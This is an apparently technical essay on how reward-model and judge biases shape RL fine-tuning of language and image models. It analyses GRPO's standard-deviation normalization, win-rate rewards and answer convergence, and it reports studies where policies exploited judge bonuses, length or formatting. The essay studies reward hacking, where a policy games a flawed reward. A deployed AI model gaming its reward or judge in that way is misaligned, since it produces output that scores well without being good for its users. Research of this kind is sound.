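Plain policy-gradient methods preserve the size of score differences. They sample a group of answers and subtract a baseline, such as the group's mean score, from each score. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training raises or lowers the answer's log-probability in proportion to it. In a group that scores 7.01, 7.02, 7.00 and 7.03, the advantages are −0.005, 0.005, −0.015 and 0.015. In a group that scores 4, 6, 2 and 8, they are −1, 1, −3 and 3, so each answer's weight in the update is 200 times as large.

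Razin and colleagues worked out how slow training becomes when most groups look like the first one. Let V be the variance of the reward across one policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so cutting V to a thousandth of its value raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score.

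Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a method whose baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers in its group. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. Five weaker reward models, trained on ArmoRM's preferences, agreed with it on 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. For a sixth, they kept ArmoRM's exact ranking of all answers but moved the scores closer together.

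The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than the weaker ones. One of the weaker models worked better than ArmoRM itself in the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. Progress under the weaker models stopped sooner, and true quality sometimes fell.

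This slowness gives some protection against a biased judge. If the answers in a group are almost equal in quality, length and formatting, their scores are close and the group hardly changes the policy. The protection fails when the answers differ widely in length.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

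| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.01, 7.02, 7.00, 7.03 | 7.015 | 0.011 | −0.45, 0.45, −1.34, 1.34 |
| 4, 6, 2, 8 | 5 | 2.236 | −0.45, 0.45, −1.34, 1.34 |

The two groups now push the policy equally hard. Whenever a group's scores differ, its squared advantages add up to the number of answers. Four identical scores produce no update, but raising one of them by a thousandth of a point produces a full-sized one. Programs usually add a small constant to avoid division by zero, but it matters only when the scores are practically identical.

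In groups of two answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the gap between the scores (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*). If the scores differ by d, each lies d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. GRPO with two answers therefore discards the size of the gap, as a preference pair does.

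The division does not make bias more important within a group. The score is the sum of quality and bias, so the advantage is

(q − mean q)/σ_s + (b − mean b)/σ_s

where σ_s is the standard deviation of the scores. Both parts have the same divisor, so the bias-to-quality ratio and the chance of a flip stay exactly as they were. What changes is how much each group counts compared with other groups.

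Suppose a training set mixes wide prompts, where the quality of the policy's answers has a spread of 1.0, with narrow prompts, where that spread is 0.1. The spread of bias is 0.2 in both. A small training step changes average quality and average bias in proportion to their covariance with the advantage. Without the division, a group contributes σ_q² to the change in quality and σ_b² to the change in bias. Dividing by the score spread σ_s multiplies both contributions by about 1 for a wide prompt and 4.5 for a narrow one. The table shows how much bias the policy gains for each point of quality.

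| Share of narrow prompts | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| All | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The division makes no difference when all the prompts are of one kind. With mixed prompts, it gives narrow groups, where bias decides most choices, as much weight as groups with real differences in quality. When 90% of the prompts are narrow, the policy gains more bias than quality, although the judge has not changed.

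The division keeps prompts with the widest range of scores from dominating every step, since judges tend to use a wider range on some prompts than on others. It also removes the slowness that Razin and colleagues found, at least when a reward model has simply shrunk all its scores by the same factor. The division makes the policy learn from small score differences, which is useful when the judge is accurate, but it does the same when the judge is biased.

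### Win rates instead of scores

Researchers who train image generators noticed the problem because they could see it in the images. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

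Wang and colleagues attribute this to an "illusory advantage". The eight images look alike, so their scores are tightly clustered, and the division turns tiny gaps into large advantages. Of the two reward models, HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores, and the images produced by training on it deteriorated sooner. This fits the explanation, but with only two reward models, some other difference between them could be responsible.

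They also derive that the update size is proportional to 1/σ_s, which implies that it would grow without limit as σ_s shrinks. But the derivation treats the distances from the mean as fixed, and they shrink along with σ_s. A tightly clustered group therefore gets the same total push as any other group, and the harm comes from giving it full weight.

In their remedy, a pairwise judge compares every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The training algorithm still subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. On UniGenBench, their own benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what the prompt asked for.

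| Training reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Turning the same judge's scores into win rates added 0.70 points, and replacing the judge with a pairwise one added another 5.14, so most of the improvement came with the new judge. Wang and colleagues regard the change to win rates as the key to stability because it considerably reduced the drift toward dark images even with the original judge. Their evidence for this reduction is mainly sample images. Scores from three reward models not used in training differed little between the two uses of UnifiedReward.

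Win rates can even exaggerate near-ties. If a judge ranks eight images without contradicting itself, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 in equal steps. Suppose seven images score 7.00, 7.01 and so on up to 7.06, and the eighth scores 9.00. With scores as the reward, the eighth image gets an advantage of 2.64, and the other seven get between −0.42 and −0.33. With win rates, the eighth gets 1.53, and the others range from −1.53 for the image at 7.00 to 1.09 for the one at 7.06, so seven images with nearly equal scores produce most of the update.

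If bias determines the order of those seven, win rates make the policy learn more from that bias. A pairwise judge that always prefers the darker of two equally good images would rank the whole group by darkness and give win rates from 0 to 1. But win rates also limit the effect of extreme scores. If the 9.00 were a large mistake by the judge, win rates would give that image an advantage of 1.53 instead of 2.64. This may be why they reduced the dark drift even with the same reward model.

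A pairwise judge could also be better at near-ties, as Wang and colleagues argue, because it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to give each an accurate score. The gain of 5.14 points fits that argument but doesn't show how the judge decides when the images are equally good. Wang and colleagues also tested the method with errors by reversing each verdict with a 10% probability, and the score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals don't favor any particular kind of image, so they largely cancel out over many prompts. A judge that consistently preferred dark images in 10% of comparisons would be a harder test.

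Gao and colleagues, who analyzed GRPO without the division, also found that when a developer adds win rates to an ordinary score, the win rates get K/(K − 1) times their intended weight relative to that score, where K is the number of answers in a group. That is double the intended weight in groups of two and a seventh more in groups of eight. Each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the win rates in a group always average one half. Subtracting the group's mean therefore leaves the expected update from the win rates unchanged, but it shrinks the update from the ordinary score, because each answer's own score is part of the mean.

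### Training without the division

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another image generator, using groups of 24 images. One task rewarded images for accurately reproducing a piece of text. They then scored the images on measures not used in training. The last version in the table also includes a penalty for moving far from the original model.

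| Version | Text accuracy (trained) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without division, with penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Skipping the division barely reduced text accuracy and improved all the other scores, though they stayed below the untrained model's. Skipping it recovered about half of the loss in the aesthetic score but only 13% of the loss in HPSv3. In a second task, which rewarded the right number and arrangement of objects, it lowered the trained reward from 0.95 to 0.94 and raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the untrained model's 9.70.

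These partial gains agree with the arithmetic for mixed prompts. Skipping the division reduces the weight of groups whose scores hardly differ, but it doesn't correct the scores. A reward that checks only the text doesn't fall when the background is blurred. The penalty protected the other measures better, but it limited text accuracy to 0.86.

Without the division, close scores also produce small updates again, which brings back the slow learning that Razin and colleagues described. He and colleagues saw little sign of this, perhaps because text accuracy varies widely when a model gets many words wrong.

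### Dividing two rewards separately

Mathematics is a clearer test, because a program can check the final answer. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems using groups of eight answers per problem, and tested it on competition problems from OlympiadBench. When the answer check is the only reward, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. The share of answers with no influence on training rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved.

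A judge that grades the reasoning can still score such answers differently. Tan and colleagues used a language model that compared each solution with a reference and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1. With this grade as the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, and then the answers started getting longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade rose toward 1. The answers eventually reached about 6,500 tokens.

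On one problem that the model could not solve, it began all three sampled answers sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated vector exercise and solved that neatly. Tan and colleagues suggest that a few long, wrong answers got undeserved grades above zero. The division would then have given those answers positive advantages in groups where the other answers were also wrong, so the policy produced more of them.

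Multiplying the grade by the answer check prevented the collapse but barely raised peak accuracy, from 46.3% with the check alone to 46.7%. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between their scores accounts for most of the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes differences in the grade small.

Tan and colleagues instead calculated two advantages and added them. They calculated one from the answer check over the whole group, and the other from the judge's grade over the correct answers only, using a separate mean and standard deviation. Peak accuracy rose to 51.3%.

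The second division gives the judge a lot of influence. If all eight answers are correct and the judge gives one of them 0.5 and the rest 1, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A single wrong answer among seven correct ones also gets −2.65 from the answer check, so a small gap in the explanation counts as much as a wrong result. This worked because the judge was usually right. On 332 correct answers, its grade matched the majority grade of three people 94.6% of the time.

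Tan and colleagues tested whether any signal would have helped by replacing the judge's grade with the answer's length or random numbers. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench in matched runs.

| Signal added to the answer check | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's grade, among correct answers | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, among correct answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
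| Length, among all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |
| Random grades with three levels, among correct answers | 42.4% | 37.4% |

The length signal is like a judge that favors longer answers regardless of quality. It did limited damage when it applied only to correct answers, but it destroyed the policy when it applied to the whole group, even though the reward still included the answer check. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the check contributes nothing and length gets its full weight, so on hard problems the policy learned only to write more. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a wrong answer much longer than the others could gain more reward from its length than it lost for being wrong.

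Noise can also do harm, because the division makes each random difference as large as a real one. The run with random grades finished 5.6 points below the run with no added signal.

### Does the size of the bias matter?

Under the ratio account, a larger bias should shift the policy more. CHERRL allows a test of this because its bias has a known size. In this test environment, Wang and colleagues (not the *Pref-GRPO* team) added a bonus for one feature to a clean judge score.

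In the six settings where the policy learned to exploit the bonus, it also scored lower on tests without the bonus than the model did after clean training. On a benchmark of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after clean training, while the three policies that had learned to exploit a bonus on such tasks scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after clean training, while the three exploiting policies scored 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4.

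Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in two of the settings. One bonus rewarded a stock closing phrase in answers to health questions, and the other rewarded a rigid three-part format in instruction-following tasks. The onset is the step at which exploitation became established. The other columns show how many steps the feature then took to spread from 20% of answers to 60% for the phrase, and from 20% to 30% for the format.

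| Bonus | Phrase: onset | Phrase: steps to spread | Format: onset | Format: steps to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

In both settings, the phrase started spreading earlier when the bonus was larger. After that, it spread at nearly the same speed for all but the smallest bonus, with which it spread more slowly.

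Dividing by the standard deviation explains part of this pattern. Suppose the clean scores in a group of eight have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the feature. If one answer has the feature and an average clean score, its advantage is 1.18 with a bonus of 0.3 and 2.26 with a bonus of 1.0. The advantage can't exceed 2.65, because a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation. If four answers have the feature, the same change in bonus raises their average advantage only from 0.60 to 0.93, and it can't exceed 1. So the size of the bonus should matter more when the feature is rare than when it is common, which fits the results for the phrase.

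By the same arithmetic, the larger bonus should have made the format spread noticeably faster, but it didn't, probably because the model had difficulty producing the format at all. The ratio measures how strongly the scores favor a feature among the answers the policy has already written, but not how easily training can make the policy write more answers like them. For the format, that apparently mattered more than the size of the bonus.

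The two settings are a limited test of the ratio account, because all three bonuses were large for a clean score that runs from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also varied only the bonus, not the spread of the clean scores. If the ratio account is right, a bonus of 0.01 among answers whose clean scores differ by about 0.004 should produce the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5 among answers whose clean scores differ by about 0.2. Testing that would take runs with a small bonus and nearly equal clean scores.

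## What happens to the ratio as a model improves and its answers converge

Training is supposed to remove a policy's worst answers. If the remaining answers are closer in quality but the judge's bias varies among them as much as before, the bias-to-quality ratio rises, and bias decides more of the choices. Whether this happens depends on the task, on how good the policy already was, and on whether the features that the judge favors also start to vary less.

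### Success rates near zero and near one

On a right-or-wrong task with a success rate of p, σ_q is √(p(1 − p)). The table shows how much of the selection is due to bias as the policy improves, if the spread of bias stays at 0.1, a tenth of the value of a correct answer. The third column applies when the update is proportional to the scores. The last column also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, for groups of eight.

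| Success rate | σ_q | Bias share | Bias share with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 17% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 50% | 77% |

The bias in this example almost never makes the judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one, because the difference in bias would have to exceed one point, about seven times its standard deviation. The bias decides the choice when the answers are all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 0.99, this happens in 98% of pairs and 92% of groups of eight. GRPO's division gives those groups full weight, so the last column rises faster. The policy has almost nothing left to learn about correctness from such prompts, but it can still learn the judge's bias.

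By the same formula, the bias share is also 50% for a weak model with a success rate of 0.01, and it falls to 4% as the success rate rises to 0.50. On a hard task, the influence of bias therefore decreases as the model improves, until the model succeeds about half the time, and increases after that.

An average success rate over many prompts doesn't show how much answers to the same prompt differ in correctness. A policy that averages 90% may be right 90% of the time on every prompt, which gives a spread of 0.3 on each. Or it may always be right on nine prompts out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, which gives a spread of 0 on each.

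In real training runs, the spread of correctness usually shrinks, though not always steadily. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the standard deviation of the reward across each prompt's samples declines steadily under GRPO, as more prompts reach the point where all their samples earn the same reward. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, reports that groups with equal or nearly equal rewards tended to become more common. The policy had become consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others, so part of the narrowing came from repetition rather than improvement. In *CERO* (2026), the variance within groups of eight fell and then rebounded during training.

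### Graded quality can improve without narrowing

When quality is a matter of degree, a policy can improve without its answers becoming more alike. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the exact solution, which is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

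Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_q, and that the score is quality alone. After training, the density of quality is proportional to

e^(−(q − μ)²/(2σ_q²)) · e^(q/β)

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with mean μ + σ_q²/β and the same standard deviation σ_q. If the score also contains an independent, normally distributed bias, the average bias rises by σ_b²/β and its standard deviation doesn't change either. The ratio therefore stays the same however much the policy improves.

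This result depends on the bell curve having no upper limit, so that there is always some chance of a better answer. A right-or-wrong task has a ceiling, and on such a task the same rule multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). When β is 0.5, applying the rule once raises a 50% success rate to 88%, and applying it again raises it to 98%, so the spread of quality shrinks quickly.

Best-of-n selection followed by fine-tuning narrows the spread of scores even when they follow a bell curve, because the winners are more alike than the samples they came from. The scores of best-of-16 winners have a standard deviation 0.54 times that of all the samples. If a policy started with a quality spread of 1.0 and a bias spread of 0.2 and learned to reproduce these winners exactly, its quality spread would fall to 0.57 while its bias spread would hardly change. The ratio of bias spread to quality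 spread would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, and to about 0.8 after three such rounds.

In this model, the ratio approaches 1 from either side rather than rising forever, because selection narrows whichever part of the score varies more. A ratio that starts at 2.0 falls to 1.4 after one round. The remaining answers all score nearly the same because the better ones have less bias in their favor. The calculation leaves out the new variation that real policies keep producing.

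*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty only opposes this pressure, so the amount of narrowing depends on how a developer sets the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an extreme case with very simple simulated policies and right-or-wrong rewards. With a weak penalty, 99.6% of outputs became valid on average, but entropy fell to 0.23. Entropy measures variety and is zero when a policy always gives the same output. In the exact solution, two valid answers would have kept their relative probabilities, so the reward does not require a loss of variety among correct answers.

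### What annotators reported as Llama 2 improved

As a model improves, people find its answers harder to tell apart. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches while training successive versions of a chat model. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Over the batches, the share of negligible or unsure ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute the shift to the model's improvement, which meant that annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

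The two answers in each pair came from different variants of the model with different randomness settings, so the data show convergence between closely related models, not between samples from one policy. Over the same weeks, the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as new annotators joined, and the newcomers may have used the labels differently. Meta also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. Harder prompts could have made the answers differ more or made both equally poor, so their effect on the ratings is unclear.

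Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotator on test pairs of the kind it specialized in.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
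| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall helpfulness figure of 63.2% is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top, so the "significantly better" pairs can have made up at most a third of the test set.

On the closest pairs the reward models did little better than chance, but the annotators were also unsure, and many of these labels are probably noise. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the model, which is reasonable as long as such pairs are common. Their ratings suggest that these pairs become rarer with each version, and the reward model still has to score the near-equal answers.

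### Whether strong answers make judges easier to mislead

The ratio could also worsen if judges became more susceptible to bias when the answers are good. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) report two results in *Justice or Prejudice?* that seem to point this way. They gave six judges pairs of answers, altered either the better or the worse answer or what the judge was told about it, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same.

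One alteration was a distraction, an irrelevant remark to the judge such as "Assistant A loves eating pasta". On average, the six judges kept their verdicts in 77% of cases when the remark concerned the better answer and in 80% when it concerned the worse one. The gap is small and was reversed for two judges, ChatGPT and Claude 3.5. The judges changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts when they judged the unaltered pairs again. The remark was not part of the answer, so a policy could not learn to exploit it.

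The other alteration was to rewrite an answer in an emotional tone. Judges kept their verdicts in 36% of cases when the better answer was made sad, and in 94% when the worse one was. But Ye and colleagues found that judges are generally biased against emotional language, so making the worse answer sad reinforces the verdict, while making the better answer sad can reverse it. In both experiments, "better" means better than the other answer in the pair. Neither experiment compares pairs of strong answers with pairs of weak ones.

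Ye and colleagues also found that biases affected judges more on pairs from preference datasets than on pairs from mathematics and science questions, and they suggest that the preference pairs differed less in quality. They mostly tested different biases on the two sets, however, so the results are only roughly comparable. When judges repeated a judgment with nothing changed, they gave the same verdict 97% to nearly 100% of the time on the mathematics and science pairs, but 86% to 93% of the time on the preference pairs, which is a clearer sign that the preference pairs were closer in quality.

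Jiang and colleagues, who measured how alike the models' answers were, also tested judges on answers of similar quality. For each of 50 open-ended requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5. The scores of reward models and language-model judges correlated with the average human ratings, but the correlation dropped considerably when the researchers removed the answers with unusually high or low ratings. Narrowing the range of quality would produce such a drop by itself, so the result doesn't show that the judges make larger errors on answers of similar quality.

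### Answers that converge in meaning

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how a model's answers became less varied over the stages of training. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released versions from each stage, and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They mainly measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, from 0 for identical to 1 for unrelated. It was 0.32 for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the two finished versions.

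On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one finished version, called Think, raised accuracy from 56% to 93%. Even if every problem had been equally difficult, the spread of correctness would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.26. With a bias spread of 0.1, the bias share would have risen from 4% to 13%.

Less variety does not always mean fewer wrong answers, though. Karouzos and colleagues found that about 83% of the loss of variety on an instruction-following test remained when they looked only at correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming tasks and under 10% on another. A low figure means that quality varies less mainly because the model has stopped making mistakes, while a high one means that correct answers have also become more alike, which may reduce the differences that a biased judge can act on.

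Early training data can narrow a policy's answers before a judge has any influence on them. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning to imitate answers written by two other models. DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks restored 4. The other finished version lost 38% in the imitation stage and 23 points in DPO. A third set of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of its variety on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems.

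Imitation doesn't always narrow a model's range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' outputs with that of the data they are meant to match, and finds that some models' outputs vary too much on some datasets.

Similar text is also a poor measure of similar quality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined the similarity scores that Jiang and colleagues used. Answers to the same prompt look alike even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs from Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

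Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, in 18.4% (some answers offered several). The ideas were concentrated, but one river metaphor can be much better written than another. None of these measures shows how much σ_q shrank.

### A bias that removes variety

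Some biases themselves reduce the variety of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to prefer typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. They write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of this preference.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in a dataset where people had rated each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, so the more typical answer should have had no advantage if only correctness mattered. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Part of the typical answer's advantage may reflect real quality, because a typical answer can also be clearer, and a correctness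 rating doesn't capture everything that makes an answer helpful.

The formula shows what such a preference does to answers that are equally good. Putting this reward into the exponential rule for the best policy makes each answer's new probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ at 2, the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ at 6, which a weaker penalty β could produce, the most typical joke takes 95%. The true usefulness term can outweigh this effect when one joke is clearly better, but among equally good jokes typicality alone determines which is favored, which is why *Verbalized Sampling* calls it a tie-breaker.

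This case follows the ratio account closely, but the bias also reduces its own spread. When a policy tells the same joke 95% of the time, the judge rarely has two jokes of different typicality to compare.

### When style converges too

Any bias toward a feature that an answer either has or lacks can lose its effect in the same way. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for a closing summary, and the policy answers 99% of questions correctly. If half of its answers have a summary, the bonus has a spread of 0.05, and the bias share is 20%. If 99% of them have one, the bonus has a spread of 0.01, and the bias share is 1%. The ratio is then 0.1, the same as for a policy that is right half the time and adds a summary half the time. The ratio rises only if quality converges faster than the features the judge rewards.

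Karouzos and colleagues provide some evidence on whether answers converge faster in wording or in meaning. After training, variety in wording stayed level or rose while variety in meaning fell. On a story-writing task, Think's variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories also beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A judge that responds to phrasing would still have had many differences to act on, even among stories with similar content. Some of the rise in wording variety may come from the model repeating itself less after training.

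In the reinforcement-learning stage, however, variety in wording fell on nearly all tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues think this stage standardizes the surface form of answers. Neither measure captures length or formatting, the features for which judge biases are best documented. The data therefore don't show whether differences in those features shrink more slowly than differences in quality.

A developer can also change the prompts. In the same study, after the imitation stage, Think kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where it answered 92% of the problems correctly, and 54% on geometry problems, where it answered half correctly. Harder prompts that bring the success rate back toward one half can restore differences in correctness that were lost as the model improved, which is why *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) treats a success rate near 0.5 as ideal. In *Spend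 Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, a filter that concentrated each batch on prompts with mixed results kept the spread of rewards higher than ordinary GRPO did throughout training, and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy.

Those rewards came from checking answers against known solutions. A judge that has no such check and often misses the policy's mistakes would gain less from harder prompts, and length or formatting could still decide its choice.

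## Ways to make quality differences count for more

Remedies for biased choices can widen the quality differences between the answers, shrink the bias differences, or keep the least reliable score gaps out of training. The table starts from the earlier example, with a quality spread σ_q of 0.1 and a bias spread σ_b of 0.2, and changes one or both spreads. The gains are again for the best of 16 samples.

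| Change | σ_q | σ_b | Chance of a flip | Quality gain | Bias gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 35% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Halve σ_b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Double σ_q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Double both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 35% | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The chance of a flip depends only on the ratio σ_b/σ_q, so halving σ_b and doubling σ_q have the same effect on it, since both lower the ratio from 2 to 1. But doubling σ_q makes the winner's gains in quality and bias over the other samples twice as large as halving σ_b does, so a policy trained on the winners improves faster and also picks up the bias faster. The last row matters because several ways of widening σ_q also widen σ_b.

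### Widening the quality differences

On tasks with right and wrong answers, harder prompts increase σ_q by bringing the success rate back toward one half. This helps much less if the judge has no answer checker and misses the policy's mistakes.

Drawing the candidates from several models also increases σ_q, but it widens differences in style too. In the plastic-bottle example, with a judge whose bias follows the number of ideas, pooling the models' answers would still lower the flip rate from 20% to 15%, because it widens the differences in originality more than those in the number of ideas.

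If the same model always writes the winning answer, a policy can learn that model's style instead of what makes its answers better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference data from two fixed models, where one model's answer is always labeled the winner without a judge. Policies trained with DPO on such pairs consistently did worse than those trained on data from more models, whatever the models' families and sizes. In some settings, stylistic features alone separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, so a policy could fit the data by copying a style. Adding more models, still without a judge, improved most of the policies.

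Controlling for an obvious feature may not solve this. *More is Less* (2025) used DPO to make models safer, with chosen answers from an existing dataset and rejected answers written by models. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 51% of the time. With three different controls, one of which matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, the rates were 49%, 60% and 53%. Matching average length still leaves length differences within individual pairs.

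Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers may also help less than expected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) kept the chosen answers the same and varied the rejected ones to change the gap. The wider gap improved the trained models by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

A third way to widen σ_q is to compare answers to different prompts. Some prompts draw better answers than others, so two answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two answers to the same one. The Bradley–Terry model does not require both answers to have the same prompt, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposed such comparisons for training reward models.

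Labels are more accurate when answers differ more in quality. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer with the Bradley–Terry probability and quality follows a normal distribution. If one policy's answers to a prompt have a σ_q of 1 point, the annotator labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. With a σ_q of 2 points, the figure is 77.8%. Sun and colleagues proved that comparing across prompts never lowers the expected accuracy under fairly general conditions, mainly that the quality distribution is symmetric with a single peak and that the annotator's accuracy rises with the quality gap at a decreasing rate.

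One study trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons, using six base models and two datasets, and tested each by having it pick the best of 500 answers. A stronger reward model made the comparisons, with random errors added, and also scored the chosen answers. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten answers per prompt and built two artificial training sets. One paired the two middle-ranked answers, and the other paired the best with the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. With the best-and-worst pairs, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs mostly disappeared.

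Sun and colleagues also report that random pairs from one model had about the same average gap as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary training data contains many close pairs. The similarity is probably only rough, because for ten draws from a bell curve, the expected gap is 0.25σ_q between the middle two, 1.13σ_q for a random pair and 3.08σ_q between the best and worst. The gap for random pairs should therefore be several times the gap for middle pairs, though still closer to it than to the gap for extreme pairs.

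These experiments test protection against random errors, not bias. Comparing answers across prompts can also widen bias differences, because some topics call for longer or more heavily formatted answers, and it brings back any preference the judge has for a whole topic. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds that the method needs a single scale for comparing answers to any two prompts, and that what a reward model learns from one prompt may not carry over to another.

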